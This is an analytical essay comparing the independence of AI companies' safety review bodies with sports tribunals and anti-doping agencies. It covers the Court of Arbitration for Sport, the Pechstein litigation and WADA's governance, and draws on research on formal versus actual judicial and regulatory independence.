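# Can AI companies' safety review bodies stay independent under pressure? The evidence from sports tribunals and anti-doping bodies

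## What safety review bodies do and what makes one independent

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have set up bodies to check their safety decisions. At OpenAI, a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can stop a model's release. At Anthropic, a trust can choose most of the company's directors. Both are review bodies, meaning committees, boards, trusts or tribunals that check the decisions of an organisation they belong to or depend on. Sports organisations have run review bodies for much longer, including a court that hears appeals against doping bans and agencies that test athletes for drugs. For about thirty years, people in sport have argued over whether those bodies can decide freely.

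In both AI and sport, an organisation creates a review body, usually pays for it, often picks its members, and then asks it to refuse the organisation when necessary. The question is what makes a body able to do that.

Economists who study courts offer an explanation of why anyone would set up such a body. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (Voigt, Gutmann and Feld, 2014) starts from a government that promises to respect its citizens' property. The government has every reason to make this promise before citizens invest, but once they have built factories, it has a reason to break it. Citizens can see this coming, so they invest less, and the government collects less tax than it would if it could bind itself to the promise. A court that can rule against the government binds it. An AI company that promises to hold back a dangerous model is in a similar position, because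 the promise is easy to make until the model is finished and a competitor is about to launch. But whoever is tempted to break the promise will also be tempted to weaken the court, a conflict of motives that *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (Feld and Voigt, 2003) built into its study of politicians and judges.

Organisations sometimes also set up independent bodies to look respectable. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how independent regulators spread across countries partly by imitation. Once the independent agency had become the approved way to regulate a market, governments had to justify not having one. A body set up for this reason can serve its purpose without ever stopping anything.

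### The bodies in question

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, gives the final ruling in most international sports disputes. A separate council, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), runs it and chooses the list of arbitrators. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein spent years in the courts disputing that a tribunal set up this way is independent.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, writes the rules on doping and monitors whether countries and sports bodies follow them. Governments and the Olympic movement jointly fund and govern it, and WADA has been reforming these arrangements since 2018. A national anti-doping organisation (NADO) runs the testing in each country, directing the collection of samples and managing the results.

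OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names. The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company by appointing its directors. The Safety Advisory Group consists of staff who assess the risks of models and advise management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence decisions about safeguards and releases indirectly, by appointing a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

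### What "independent" means

Formal independence, which the research literature calls de jure, is the independence written into statutes, contracts and rules of appointment. Actual, or de facto, independence is how far a body in practice decides against the wishes of those who can reward or punish it. Actual independence is much harder to observe. A committee that has approved every release may be controlled by management, or it may have looked at a run of safe models and agreed that they should be released. An outsider can learn much only from cases where the committee and management wanted different things.

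Impartiality, unlike independence, concerns a reviewer's attitude to a particular case. An arbitrator who owes nothing to a sports federation and is beyond its power is independent, but may still be partial because they detest the athlete before the panel. Conversely, a fair-minded employee may judge an employer's conduct honestly, though outsiders have little reason to rely on that judgment.

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, turns these ideas into rules by setting two grades of independence for the panels that hear doping cases. The lower grade, operational independence, bars board members, staff, consultants and officials of the anti-doping organisation in charge of a case from sitting on the panel, along with anyone who investigated the case or helped decide whether to bring it. The same people may not serve as clerks who help draft the ruling.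 Neither the organisation nor anyone else may interfere in the hearing or the decision. Panels that hear appeals must also meet the higher grade, institutional independence. Neither the organisation that handled the case nor any national sports body may run the appeal panel, have authority over it or have any connection with it.

The Code defines operational independence separately for NADOs. A NADO must have safeguards that keep others from unduly influencing its management and daily work, including how it allocates staff and money. Nobody may help run a NADO while also helping to run a national sports body or the government department responsible for sport. *Operational Independence of National Anti-Doping Organizations under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code* (2020), WADA's guide to the previous edition of the Code, describes a NADO as independent if it can act without others governing,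 controlling or instructing it. For instance, it should not need a minister's approval to test a particular athlete. The guide also warns that having the right rules is only half of compliance, since somebody has to enforce them and change old habits where necessary.

These grades allow a rough first assessment of the AI companies' bodies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would miss even the lower grade, because its members work for the company whose models they assess. A board committee could not reach the higher grade, because it is part of the organisation it reviews. Both can still be useful. *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), a history by iNADO, the association of national anti-doping organisations, accepts that independence "cannot be absolute", since a body needs funding and should account for how it spends the money. It objects to funders expecting influence over daily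 decisions in return.

### Six points at which pressure enters

The measures that researchers use to assess the independence of courts and regulators largely overlap with the rules that WADA wrote for NADOs. They can be grouped by the six points at which an organisation can gain influence over its reviewers.

1. Appointment. Whoever chooses the members can choose agreeable ones. Voigt and colleagues give a court the best mark when judges or other jurists select its members, and the worst when one powerful politician does.
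2. Governing seats. The organisation under review may hold seats on the board that sits above the reviewers. WADA tolerates officials from government and sport on a NADO's oversight board, provided that the board stays out of operational decisions.
3. Money. A funder can cut a budget or let it stagnate without giving a reason. In the same guide WADA classes the lack of guaranteed resources as a "critical" failing and a faulty governance structure only as "high priority", the next level down.
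4. Removal. This includes dismissal, but also abolishing the body or declining to renew a term. A reviewer who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.
5. Power and information. The body needs the authority to stop something, and it needs to know what it is being asked to let through.
6. Outside enforcement. If the organisation ignores a decision, someone else, such as a court or a regulator, has to be able to make it comply.

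A body can be strong on five of these and fail on the sixth. For example, an AI company could set up a safety committee of five outside experts chosen by an independent search firm. The members serve single six-year terms for a fixed fee, own no shares, and don't answer to any board on which the company has a seat. They can be removed only for misconduct. They can block any release, and a contract lets a court enforce the block. But they have too little information to judge a release, because all they receive is a twelve-page summary from the product team two days before each launch.

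Suppose a new model helps testers break into a simulated power grid. The head of the product team reasonably thinks the test was badly designed and leaves the result out of the summary the committee receives. The committee votes five to nil for release. Nobody pressured the members, but they would have voted differently had they known about the result. The committee looks excellent on paper, and a researcher who measured its independence in practice by counting dismissals and pay cuts would find none and might well score it highly too.

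### Why compare AI companies with sport

Athletes who dislike the anti-doping rules cannot enter another Olympic Games with different ones. Similarly, people whom an AI model might harm did not choose the company's safety committee and cannot switch to a stricter one. Because neither group can leave, the threat of losing them does not keep reviewers honest.

The rule-makers in sport also help to pay for the review. Governments fund most NADOs, and they want their own athletes to win. iNADO describes the worst results of this conflict of interest. East Germany's government promoted the use of steroids by its athletes for decades. In Russia, the law professor Richard McLaren reported to WADA in 2016, the Ministry of Sport directed a scheme to swap athletes' samples, with the security service's help, so that athletes who had doped could compete at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Pressure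 can also be milder. Australia's anti-doping agency investigated drug use in the country's two biggest professional sports during a federal election, and evidence later came out in court that the government had tried to influence the conduct and timing of the investigation. AI companies likewise operate among governments that want their own country's industry to lead.

The most instructive cases for AI companies may be the sports organisations that tried to police themselves. In the 1980s the Australian Institute of Sport both developed elite athletes and tested them for drugs. A Senate committee concluded in 1989 that the institute's testing policy was "worse than no drug program at all", because athletes on drugs could cite the programme as proof that they were clean. In 2015 an inquiry commissioned by cycling's world federation found that the federation's leaders had taken part in day-to-day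 anti-doping decisions while staying close to riders under heavy suspicion. International federations are in the position closest to an AI company's, because they have a product to sell and a reputation to protect. Some have since moved anti-doping work into separate units or handed it to an outside agency, but others have not. The 2027 Code only encourages them to do so, although it requires NADOs to be independent.

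The comparison's weaknesses are clearest with CAS. A tribunal hears two opposing parties after the event, and each has a motive to find flaws in the other's evidence. A safety committee decides in private before a release, usually on evidence that management has prepared, and nobody in the room has the job of arguing the other side. It has to judge what a model might do, whereas a doping panel considers what was in a sample. CAS also often judges an athlete at the request of a sports organisation, while a safety committee judges the organisation that set it up.

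This affects how failures come to light. When a tribunal favours federations, some of the athletes who lose will complain loudly, as Pechstein did. But if a safety committee approves a model it should have stopped, there may be no losing party who knows that it made a decision.

A NADO resembles a safety committee more closely than CAS does in some of these ways. It acts without waiting for a dispute, and it collects its own samples, a power most safety committees have no equivalent of. Inspectors who depend on what their hosts show them do worse. iNADO notes that a Council of Europe team visited Russia in 2013 to check compliance with the European anti-doping convention, and that the team's report disclosed nothing like what a WADA commission found two years later. Sport's lessons about appointments, seats, money and removal should carry over fairly well, because they concern who controls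 the rewards and punishments. Sports hearings are a poorer guide to what a committee needs when it has only one side's evidence.

### How far written rules produce real independence

Researchers have found only a weak link between formal and actual independence in courts and regulatory agencies, so an outsider probably can't judge how independent a review body is just by reading its charter.

Feld and Voigt built two scores for each country's highest court. The formal score has twelve components drawn from legal texts, including how hard it is to change the court's powers, who appoints the judges and for how long, who sets their pay, who allocates cases, and whether the court must publish its reasons. The actual score has eight components drawn from events: how long judges stayed, whether any were removed early, whether their pay and the court's budget held their value, whether the government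 changed the number of judges, and whether it carried out the court's rulings. Each component runs from 0 to 1, and a single early removal sets that component to 0. Across 57 countries, the actual score had a positive effect on economic growth, while the formal score had no effect.

Hayo and Voigt (2003), in *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, compared the two scores directly. Across 80 countries, the correlation was 0.22, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This means that one score accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. When Voigt and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer data for 114 countries, the correlation was −0.01, which is effectively zero. The result for growth held up. They estimated that a country with a fully independent court would grow 1.3 percentage points a year faster than one with a fully dependent court.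 No country makes that jump, and a more realistic improvement of one standard deviation was associated with growth 0.3 points a year faster.

The correlation of −0.01 may understate the link between formal rules and actual independence, because other scholars have judged the formal score unreliable and noise in a measure weakens its correlations. Once Hayo and Voigt allowed for other influences, they found that countries with better formal rules had more actual independence, as did those with higher incomes, parliamentary systems and more public confidence in the law. The actual score is also flawed, as Voigt and colleagues acknowledge. A court that a dictator has filled with friends and relatives scores well because he never needs to sack a judge or cut a salary.

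Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of formal and actual independence at 16 European regulators. The formal score again came from the statutes. The actual score drew on the agencies' dealings with politicians, including how often people moved between agency and political jobs, how often the two sides were in contact, how much say politicians had over the budget, and how partisan the appointments were. A one-point rise in formal independence went with a rise of 0.37 in actual independence, but the standard error was 0.43, so the true figure could easily be zero. Formal independence accounted for 5 percent of the variation in actual independence, the same share as in the 80-country study of courts. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the reverse was true of Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms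 regulator.

With only sixteen cases, the data are also compatible with a one-for-one relationship between formal and actual independence. But they do show that an individual agency's actual independence can differ greatly from what its statute would suggest. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, and those most active in European networks of regulators tended to be more independent of the industries they regulated. AI companies' review bodies are only a few years old and have no comparable network.

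The best evidence on the other side comes from *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), which studied agencies in 17 Western European countries. It measured actual independence by how quickly an agency's chief executives turned over and how often one left within six months of a change of government. On that measure, formal independence mattered a good deal, as did the rule of law and the number of political actors who had to agree before anyone could punish the agency. Central banks show a similar pattern. In the research that Voigt and colleagues survey, legal independence is a good predictor of stable money only in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Written rules seem to work where somebody outside can hold the powerful to them. The sixth point, outside enforcement, therefore matters a lot for an AI company, whose own board may be able to rewrite a committee's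 charter.

*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more formal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that politicians who can no longer give an agency orders try to compensate by appointing someone who will do what they want without being told.

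This is compatible with what Hanretty and Koop found. A government has little reason to force out a chief executive who shares its politics, so an agency under quiet party influence can have the same long tenures that they count as independence. Protecting reviewers after they are appointed also makes it more valuable to control who is appointed.

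## Who appoints the reviewers: the Court of Arbitration for Sport and the Pechstein case

When an athlete appeals to CAS against a ban, three arbitrators decide the case. When Claudia Pechstein appealed in 2009, her arbitrators came from ICAS's list. Sports organisations appointed most of ICAS's members, and her opponent was also a sports organisation. Pechstein never produced evidence that anyone had told her panel how to rule. Courts in Switzerland, Germany and Strasbourg spent much of the next fifteen years considering whether the appointments alone made the tribunal unfair.

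### From Olympic court to separate council

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) set up CAS in 1984 and kept close control of it. The IOC appointed fifteen of the first sixty members, and its president appointed another fifteen. The international federations, each of which runs a sport worldwide, appointed fifteen, as did the national Olympic committees. The IOC also paid the running costs and could change the court's statutes, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018).

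Elmar Gundel, a horse rider, challenged this arrangement in the Swiss Federal Tribunal after losing a dispute with his federation. The tribunal is Switzerland's highest court and hears challenges to CAS rulings. In 1993 it let the ruling against him stand, but the judges had reservations about CAS's organisational and financial ties to the IOC and thought it desirable for CAS to become more independent. They did not have to decide what would happen if the IOC itself were a party, because Gundel's opponent was the riding federation.

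In 1994, before such a case arose, the sports organisations created a foundation called ICAS to take over the running and financing of CAS. ICAS also writes the procedural rules and rules on parties' objections to arbitrators. It originally had twenty members, all senior jurists on renewable four-year terms.

Two Russian cross-country skiers, Larisa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, then raised the question that Gundel's case had left open, since the IOC was among their opponents. In May 2003 the Federal Tribunal ruled that the 1994 reform had made CAS independent enough, even for disputes in which the IOC had an interest. The judges considered that a list of about 200 arbitrators gave parties a real choice, even after allowing for an athlete's nationality, language and sport. CAS could also examine the facts and the law afresh and replace a federation's decision with its own, so it was more like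 an outside court than a federation's in-house tribunal. The skiers complained to the European Court of Human Rights that November, but the court never examined the matter, according to its *Q&A on the judgment Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). The Swiss ruling in Lazutina's case therefore remained the main authority on CAS's independence when Pechstein appealed.

### How a majority reproduces itself

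In Pechstein's time, the appointments worked as follows.

1. The international federations, the association of national Olympic committees and the IOC each appointed four members of ICAS, making twelve of the twenty.
2. Those twelve chose four more, after consultations, to safeguard the interests of athletes.
3. The resulting sixteen chose the last four, who had to be independent of the bodies that had appointed the others.
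4. The full council drew up the closed list, meaning a fixed list from which both parties have to pick their arbitrators. It had almost 300 names. In principle, three-fifths were people whom the IOC, the federations and the national committees had proposed. ICAS chose another fifth with athletes' interests in mind, and the last fifth from people independent of the sports bodies.
5. In each appeal, the athlete and the federation picked one arbitrator each. The president of CAS's appeals division, who was also a member of ICAS, consulted those two and appointed the chair.

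Sports bodies directly appointed twelve of the council's twenty members, or 60 percent, and those twelve helped choose the other eight. The twelve alone chose the four members for athletes. These sixteen then chose the four independent members, and the twelve could outvote the athletes' four on any candidate. The rules gave no athlete or players' union a vote at any stage. On the full council, the twelve outnumbered the other eight on every question, including who joined the list of arbitrators and who stayed on it.

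No one has to give an order for this to happen. Suppose ICAS has one place left on the list and two equally able candidates, one who has spent ten years advising federations and one who has spent ten years defending athletes. Most council members have worked with the federations' lawyer and know she is careful, but they know the athletes' lawyer only from a CV. Twelve members vote for the person they know, sincerely believing she is the safer choice. If the council makes three hundred choices this way, the list will lean towards federations. When the council's terms run out, the same organisations appoint twelve members again, and the next council starts with the same majority.

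A long list of arbitrators protects athletes less than the Swiss judges suggested in Lazutina's case. If ICAS kept to its one-fifth quotas, Pechstein could choose from about sixty arbitrators who were independent of the sports bodies, at least on paper. But an athlete chooses only one of the three panel members. The federation chooses another, so the chair is likely to have the deciding vote in a close case. The Swiss government told the Strasbourg court that the division president generally accepts a chair on whom both parties agree, but that still requires the federation's agreement.

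### Sixteen years of litigation

Before competing at the world championships in Hamar, Norway, in February 2009, Pechstein had to sign an agreement to take disputes to CAS. The International Skating Union (ISU), her sport's federation, tested the skaters' blood and found unusual values in hers. No test had found a banned substance, so the case against her relied on this blood profile. In July the ISU's disciplinary commission banned her for two years, backdated to February.

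Pechstein and the German skating federation appealed to CAS. The panel heard twelve experts over two days in October. Pechstein asked for a public hearing, but CAS held it in private and upheld the ban in November. She missed the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver.

Pechstein asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal to annul the award. She argued that the appointment system favoured federations, that the chair had once described himself as taking a "hard line" on doping, and that CAS's secretary general, who was entitled to comment on drafts, might have altered the ruling. The court rejected all of these arguments in February 2010, finding the "hard line" remark too vague to show bias and the claim about the secretary general speculative. It also held that she had forfeited her complaint about independence by not raising it while CAS was hearing the case. However, if she had objected to an arbitrator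 then, ICAS would have decided the objection.

The Swiss judges held that Pechstein had no right to a public hearing because she had gone to arbitration voluntarily, although they thought a public hearing would have been desirable. This is hard to reconcile with what the same court had written three years earlier in a tennis player's case, that a professional who refuses arbitration can only play "in the garden" and watch the competitions on television.

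She had more success in Germany, where she sued the ISU and the German federation for damages. A regional court dismissed the claim, but in January 2015 the Munich Court of Appeal declared the arbitration agreement void. The judges found that sports federations had decisive weight in the composition of CAS, and that athletes accepted this imbalance only because they could not compete otherwise. They concluded that the ISU had therefore abused its dominant position in the market for speed skating. The judges objected to compelling athletes to use a tribunal whose composition favoured the federations, not to compulsory arbitration as such.

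The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the decision less than seventeen months later, in June 2016. It agreed that the ISU had a monopoly but held that athletes accepted the arbitration clause freely. It also regarded CAS as a genuine arbitral tribunal with enough safeguards for athletes, according to the summary in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaint challenging admissibility of arbitration clause successful* (2022).

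Pechstein had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in October 2018. The court first found that she had not freely given up her right to an ordinary court, because her only alternative was to stop earning a living from her sport at that level. It found that arbitration was not compulsory for Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer whose case it heard alongside hers, because football's rules had left him free to sue in a national court. Because Pechstein's arbitration was compulsory, CAS had to give her the fair-trial guarantees of the European Convention on Human Rights, including independent judges.

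The judges held by five votes to two that CAS had been independent enough. They agreed unanimously that it should have heard Pechstein in public, because the facts were in dispute, the ban carried a stigma, and she had asked for an open hearing. She had claimed nearly €4 million from Switzerland and received €8,000. She asked for a rehearing before the court's Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, but a panel refused in February 2019, according to CAS's *ECHR judgment of 2 October 2018 is now final and binding* (2019).

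The finding on public hearings revived her German case. In June 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court set aside the 2016 judgment because the civil judges had overlooked that CAS's statutes gave athletes no right to a public hearing. Private arbitration is lawful, and the court accepted that international sport needs it. But when one party can dictate a contract, the law has to protect the other, and the state should not enforce the rulings of a tribunal that falls below minimum standards. The flaw in the statutes was enough to decide the case, whether or not Pechstein's own hearing had to be public. The court left open whether CAS's newer rules were good enough.

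The dispute returned to Munich, where the presiding judge encouraged a settlement in October 2024. Pechstein and her father then had tests at a Swiss hospital, which found that she has a mild form of an inherited red blood cell disorder. In March 2025 the ISU (2025) announced that the two sides had settled. It recognised her sporting achievements but did not say that the ban had been wrong or that the disorder explained her blood values. If the disorder did explain them, the panel got the science wrong in 2009. That would not show that the panel lacked independence, because an independent panel could have made the same mistake on the evidence available then.

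### The majority and the dissenters

The five judges in the Strasbourg majority accepted most of what Pechstein said about the structure of CAS. They agreed that sports bodies had real influence over appointments and that ICAS had to draw only a fifth of its list of arbitrators from people independent of those bodies. They noted that arbitrators served renewable terms and that ICAS could remove them for failing in their duties, giving only "brief reasons".

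The majority still found no violation, because Pechstein had offered no facts that cast doubt on the 300 or so arbitrators in general. She had objected only to the chair of her three-member panel, and she had not substantiated the objection. The majority held that the sports bodies' influence did not prove that most arbitrators on the list individually lacked independence. It therefore saw too little reason to depart from the Swiss court's view in Lazutina's case.

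In their dissent, Judges Helen Keller and Georgios Serghides argued that their colleagues had asked for the wrong kind of proof. In earlier cases, the court had looked at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from pressure, and whether the tribunal appears independent. All of these can be assessed without evidence about a particular judge. The court would reject an employment tribunal made up almost exclusively of employers' representatives, they said, even if the representative in a given case happened to be impartial. They also thought that by reserving a fifth of the list for people independent of the sports bodies, CAS's rules implied that the other arbitrators were not.

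The dissenters have the better argument about proof. Arbitrators deliberate in private, and an athlete cannot know how a panel would have voted under a different appointment system. If athletes have to prove that each arbitrator is biased, even a badly designed tribunal will usually survive a challenge, because the people accused of bias hold most of the evidence.

Their analogy to an employment tribunal is weaker. An employers' representative is there to put the employers' view, but CAS's rules allowed a federation to propose someone from outside its own membership, such as a retired judge. How closely the list resembled a panel of employers' representatives depended on who was on it. That is roughly what the majority wanted to know, but neither opinion contains a breakdown of the arbitrators' careers.

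Governments, too, usually have a say in appointing the judges who hear cases against them. The majority used a similar comparison to dismiss the complaint about money, reasoning that states pay for national courts and nobody concludes from this alone that the courts are biased towards the state. But in many countries judges stay in office until retirement and need nothing more from whoever appointed them, whereas CAS arbitrators needed ICAS's approval again after four years. The comparison with national courts is therefore a weaker defence of CAS's appointments than of its funding.

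The dissenters also disagreed with the Swiss court about closed lists. In Lazutina's case, the Swiss judges worried that parties with a free choice would pick arbitrators who knew little about sport and behaved like their lawyers. Keller and Serghides replied that companies freely choose their arbitrators in more technical fields, such as pharmaceuticals and aeronautics, without difficulty. A closed list can keep out people who lack expertise, but each party can still pick the most sympathetic person on it, and at CAS one side's organisations had more influence over who was listed.

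The European court has not revisited whether CAS is independent. In 2025 its Grand Chamber ruled on the runner Caster Semenya's case without examining that question, as White & Case's *European Court of Human Rights delivers final ruling in the case of Semenya v. Switzerland* points out.

### What CAS changed

After the Munich ruling, CAS (2015) insisted that Pechstein had had a fair trial, had not challenged the arbitrators when she could have, and had then lost twice in the Swiss court. It complained that the Munich judges had assessed the rules of 2009 and ignored later reforms. It also warned that if national courts reopened their own athletes' cases, an athlete could be free to compete in one country and banned in another. That risk is a strong argument for a single court for world sport, but not for letting sports bodies appoint most of the council that runs it.

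CAS made its clearest change after losing on the issue of public hearings. Athletes in disciplinary or ethics cases can now get a public hearing by asking for one, according to the Council of Europe's *Switzerland public hearings allowed in disciplinary proceedings before the Court of Arbitration for Sport*. CAS held one in November 2019, and in June 2020 the governments that supervise compliance with the European court's judgments ended their supervision of the case.

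The appointment reforms are harder to assess. In 2012 ICAS stopped dividing the list into fifths. Since then it has been able to appoint any suitably qualified person brought to its attention, including by the sports bodies. This ended the three-fifths share for the sports bodies' candidates, but also the guaranteed places for independent arbitrators and for those chosen with athletes in mind. By 2017 the rules also mentioned names put forward by athletes' commissions, but those commissions belong to the IOC, the federations and the national committees.

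A membership commission now reviews candidates for the list. Under the rules in CAS (2023), two of its members, including the chair, must come from the ICAS members who represent athletes or hold independent seats. The presidents of CAS's three divisions also sit on it. As a result, people whom the sports bodies did not directly appoint have more say over the list than they had in 2009, though ICAS as a whole still makes the appointments.

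CAS has also described its division presidents as independent people from outside the Olympic movement. The winter sports federations appointed Corinne Schmidhauser to ICAS, which re-elected her in 2023 to lead the appeals division. A former Olympic skier, she had served on the international ski federation's legal committee for twelve years and had been president of Switzerland's anti-doping agency. She knows the field well and held no Olympic office at the time of her re-election, but an athlete appealing against the ski federation might still prefer that someone else choose the panel's chair.

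The council's membership has shifted slightly in the sports bodies' favour. In 2022 it grew from twenty members to twenty-two to give football better representation, according to CAS's *Ammendments to the Code of Sports-related Arbitration with effect from November 1* (2022). The summer sports federations got both new seats.

| Who holds the ICAS seats | Pechstein's time | 2023–2026 term |
|---|---|---|
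| Appointees of the international federations | 4 | 6 |
| Appointees of the national Olympic committees | 4 | 4 |
| Appointees of the IOC | 4 | 4 |
| Members chosen to safeguard athletes' interests | 4 | 4 |
| Independent members | 4 | 4 |
| Share that sports bodies appoint directly | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

The bodies that appoint members also choose replacements for those who leave early. When a judge whom the IOC had appointed resigned partway through the term, the IOC chose the replacement, according to CAS's *Ms Dyala Jiménez Figueres (Costa Rica) joins the International Council of Arbitration for Sport*.

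The sports bodies' appointees are a more mixed group than the percentages suggest. ICAS (2023) listed thirteen, with one IOC seat vacant. Six held posts in sport, including FIFA's chief legal officer, the Premier League's general counsel and John Coates, who was both president of ICAS and a vice-president of the IOC. The other seven were mostly judges, law professors and arbitrators. All three of the IOC's appointees were current or former judges of high courts, and people of that standing have little to gain from pleasing a federation.

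Under the rules, a seat for athletes can go to someone from the sports establishment. Tricia Smith, one of the four athletes' representatives, had rowed at the Olympics, but she was also an IOC member, president of the Canadian Olympic Committee and vice-president of World Rowing. She also sat on the commission that reviews candidates for the arbitrators' list. Another representative, Louis Everard, ran the Dutch footballers' union, so his daily work put him on the players' side.

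Coates stepped down in 2025. By mid-2026 CAS listed Michael Lenard, another of the athletes' representatives, as acting president. He played handball at the 1984 Olympics and was later vice-president of the United States Olympic Committee. The list of arbitrators has grown to about 480, according to 33 Bedford Row's *Tope Adeyemi Appointed as Arbitrator to the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2026).

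### Two rulings on Russia

If appointments shape decisions, CAS should tend to side with federations. Two rulings from October 2026 appear to point in opposite directions.

In January 2026 the council of the International Ice Hockey Federation (IIHF) decided to keep Russian teams out of its competitions for another season, citing safety. Russia's hockey federation appealed to the IIHF's own disciplinary board, which annulled the decision in May and told the council to reconsider. The council reached the same decision in June. The two sides agreed to go straight to CAS, and on 30 October a panel ruled unanimously for Russia. The panel found that only substantiated security concerns could justify the exclusion under the IIHF's regulations, and that the IIHF had not produced enough evidence of them.

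The ruling came less than two months before the world junior championship in Canada, the first tournament affected. Associated Press' *Russia must be allowed to return to international hockey, court rules* (2026) called it a major win for Russia. The IIHF said that it disagreed and that the ruling ignored practical problems, but that it would comply.

In the curling case, by contrast, CAS dismissed two Russian appeals on 13 October. World Curling had readmitted Russian juniors but excluded adults until the end of 2026, fearing that opponents would refuse to play the Russians, hosts would refuse to stage events, and governments would refuse visas. According to CAS (2026), the panel held that the exclusion was not a punishment and that World Curling was dealing with real obstacles to running its competitions. The Curling News' *Russia Loses Court of Arbitration Curling Case* (2026) noted that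 Russian officials were reportedly preparing an appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal.

The hockey ruling is at least evidence that a panel can decide against a federation on a prominent and politically charged matter, and that the federation will accept the result. Beyond this, the two cases provide little evidence about independence. The federations had different rules and gave different reasons, and these differences might fully explain the results. CAS announced both decisions before publishing its full reasoning.

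It is also unclear which result the sports establishment wanted. The IOC had provisionally lifted its suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee in July 2026, so the hockey panel ruled against the IIHF but in the direction the IOC was already moving. A sceptic could say that CAS followed the most powerful body behind its council in the hockey case and protected a federation in the curling case. Because bias towards the establishment could explain either outcome, these cases cannot be used to test for it.

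CAS's own list of recent cases offers a slightly larger sample. Between October 2025 and October 2026, panels decided five disputes in which Russians challenged a federation's limits on their participation, if the two curling appeals count as one. The Russians clearly won the hockey case and partly won one luge case and the skiing case, where athletes could return only if they met the conditions for competing as neutrals. They lost the curling appeals and a second luge case, about whether neutrals could enter doubles events. With three full or partial wins out of five, CAS was not simply rubber-stamping federations' decisions in these cases. But the appeals concerned eligibility, and some came from national federations rather than individual athletes, so they are weak evidence of how CAS treats a skater fighting a doping ban.

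Even a count of every doping appeal could mislead, because athletes decide whether to appeal partly based on how they expect the tribunal to rule. Suppose a fair tribunal hears 100 appeals and athletes win 20. The tribunal then starts to favour federations, and athletes with middling cases stop appealing because they expect to lose. Only 40 athletes still appeal, and 8 win. The success rate is 20 percent in both periods, although 12 fewer athletes clear their names in the second.

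A more informative study would compare similar cases under different chairs, for instance those who had worked for federations and those who hadn't. Researchers would still need to account for how the division president assigns chairs to cases. If the president gave the hardest cases to the most experienced chairs, and most of these had worked for federations, results might differ even without bias.

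### A board that picks its own safety committee

A company board that appoints its own safety committee has more direct power over it than sports bodies have over a CAS panel. An athlete picks one of the panel's three arbitrators, but nobody picks a safety committee member on behalf of the people a model might harm. OpenAI's committee, for example, consists of the foundation's directors.

Adding independent members helps little if the board's appointees choose them. Suppose a board names three members of a five-person committee and asks those three to find two outside experts. The company could truthfully say that two of the five members have no connection with it, but all five would owe their places to the board or its appointees. The independent members of ICAS were likewise chosen by a group in which sports bodies' appointees had twelve of the sixteen votes. If outside organisations, such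 as a national academy of sciences, named three members and the company named two, the outside members could outvote the company's appointees, including on who should fill the next vacancy.

Outside appointment has drawbacks. The Swiss court's concern about arbitrators who don't know the subject probably applies more strongly to AI, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, have worked for them, or want to. An academy might choose someone eminent who cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one. It might also depend on the companies for research money. As a compromise, the company could name a minority of members for their technical knowledge, and an outside body could name the chair and the rest.

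A board could instead keep appointing the reviewers itself and choose people with secure reputations, as the IOC did when it put judges on ICAS. Such a committee might well act independently, but outsiders would be relying on the board's good judgment, and a later board under more pressure to release a model could choose differently without breaking any rule.

The hockey case shows the risk of relying on committees whose decisions the company can revisit. The IIHF's disciplinary board acted as an internal review body should, overruling the federation's leaders for lack of evidence. A month later the leaders made the same decision again, and a tribunal outside the federation had to stop them.

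A company's critics also shouldn't expect a court to redesign a committee. Pechstein's lawyers attacked the appointment system for years, and the only court that accepted the argument was overruled. She did win other athletes the right to a public hearing, which judges could require without dismantling CAS. The equivalent for AI companies would be to publish who nominated each committee member, what the committee decided and why. The board would still control appointments, but outsiders could at least see whether its appointees ever disagreed with it.

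## Who sits on the governing body: the reforms of the World Anti-Doping Agency

Sports bodies appointed most of the council that drew up Pechstein's list of arbitrators, but they did not vote on her case. At WADA, sports officials and government ministers vote on the committee that decides whether countries and federations have broken the anti-doping rules, and some of them run organisations that WADA monitors. Two rounds of reform since 2018 have added independent members and athletes. In 2026 WADA addressed a narrower conflict of interest with a simpler rule, barring host countries' anti-doping agencies from choosing which athletes to test at the Olympics.

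### An equal partnership

The IOC called a conference on doping in Lausanne in early 1999 and proposed an agency that it would lead. Several governments objected, including the United States through its drug-policy director. The compromise was a private Swiss foundation in which the Olympic movement and governments are equal partners. The Olympic movement paid for everything in 2000 and 2001, and governments have owed half since 2002, according to WADA's guidelines for members of its governing bodies (2026).

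The Olympic movement and governments may appoint equal numbers of WADA board members only while they pay equal amounts. If one side pays less, it gets at least one fewer seat than the other until it catches up.

Two bodies govern WADA. The Foundation Board, which usually meets once or twice a year, adopts the World Anti-Doping Code, approves the budget and elects the president. The Executive Committee runs WADA between those meetings. It hires the director general, adopts the technical standards and decides compliance cases.

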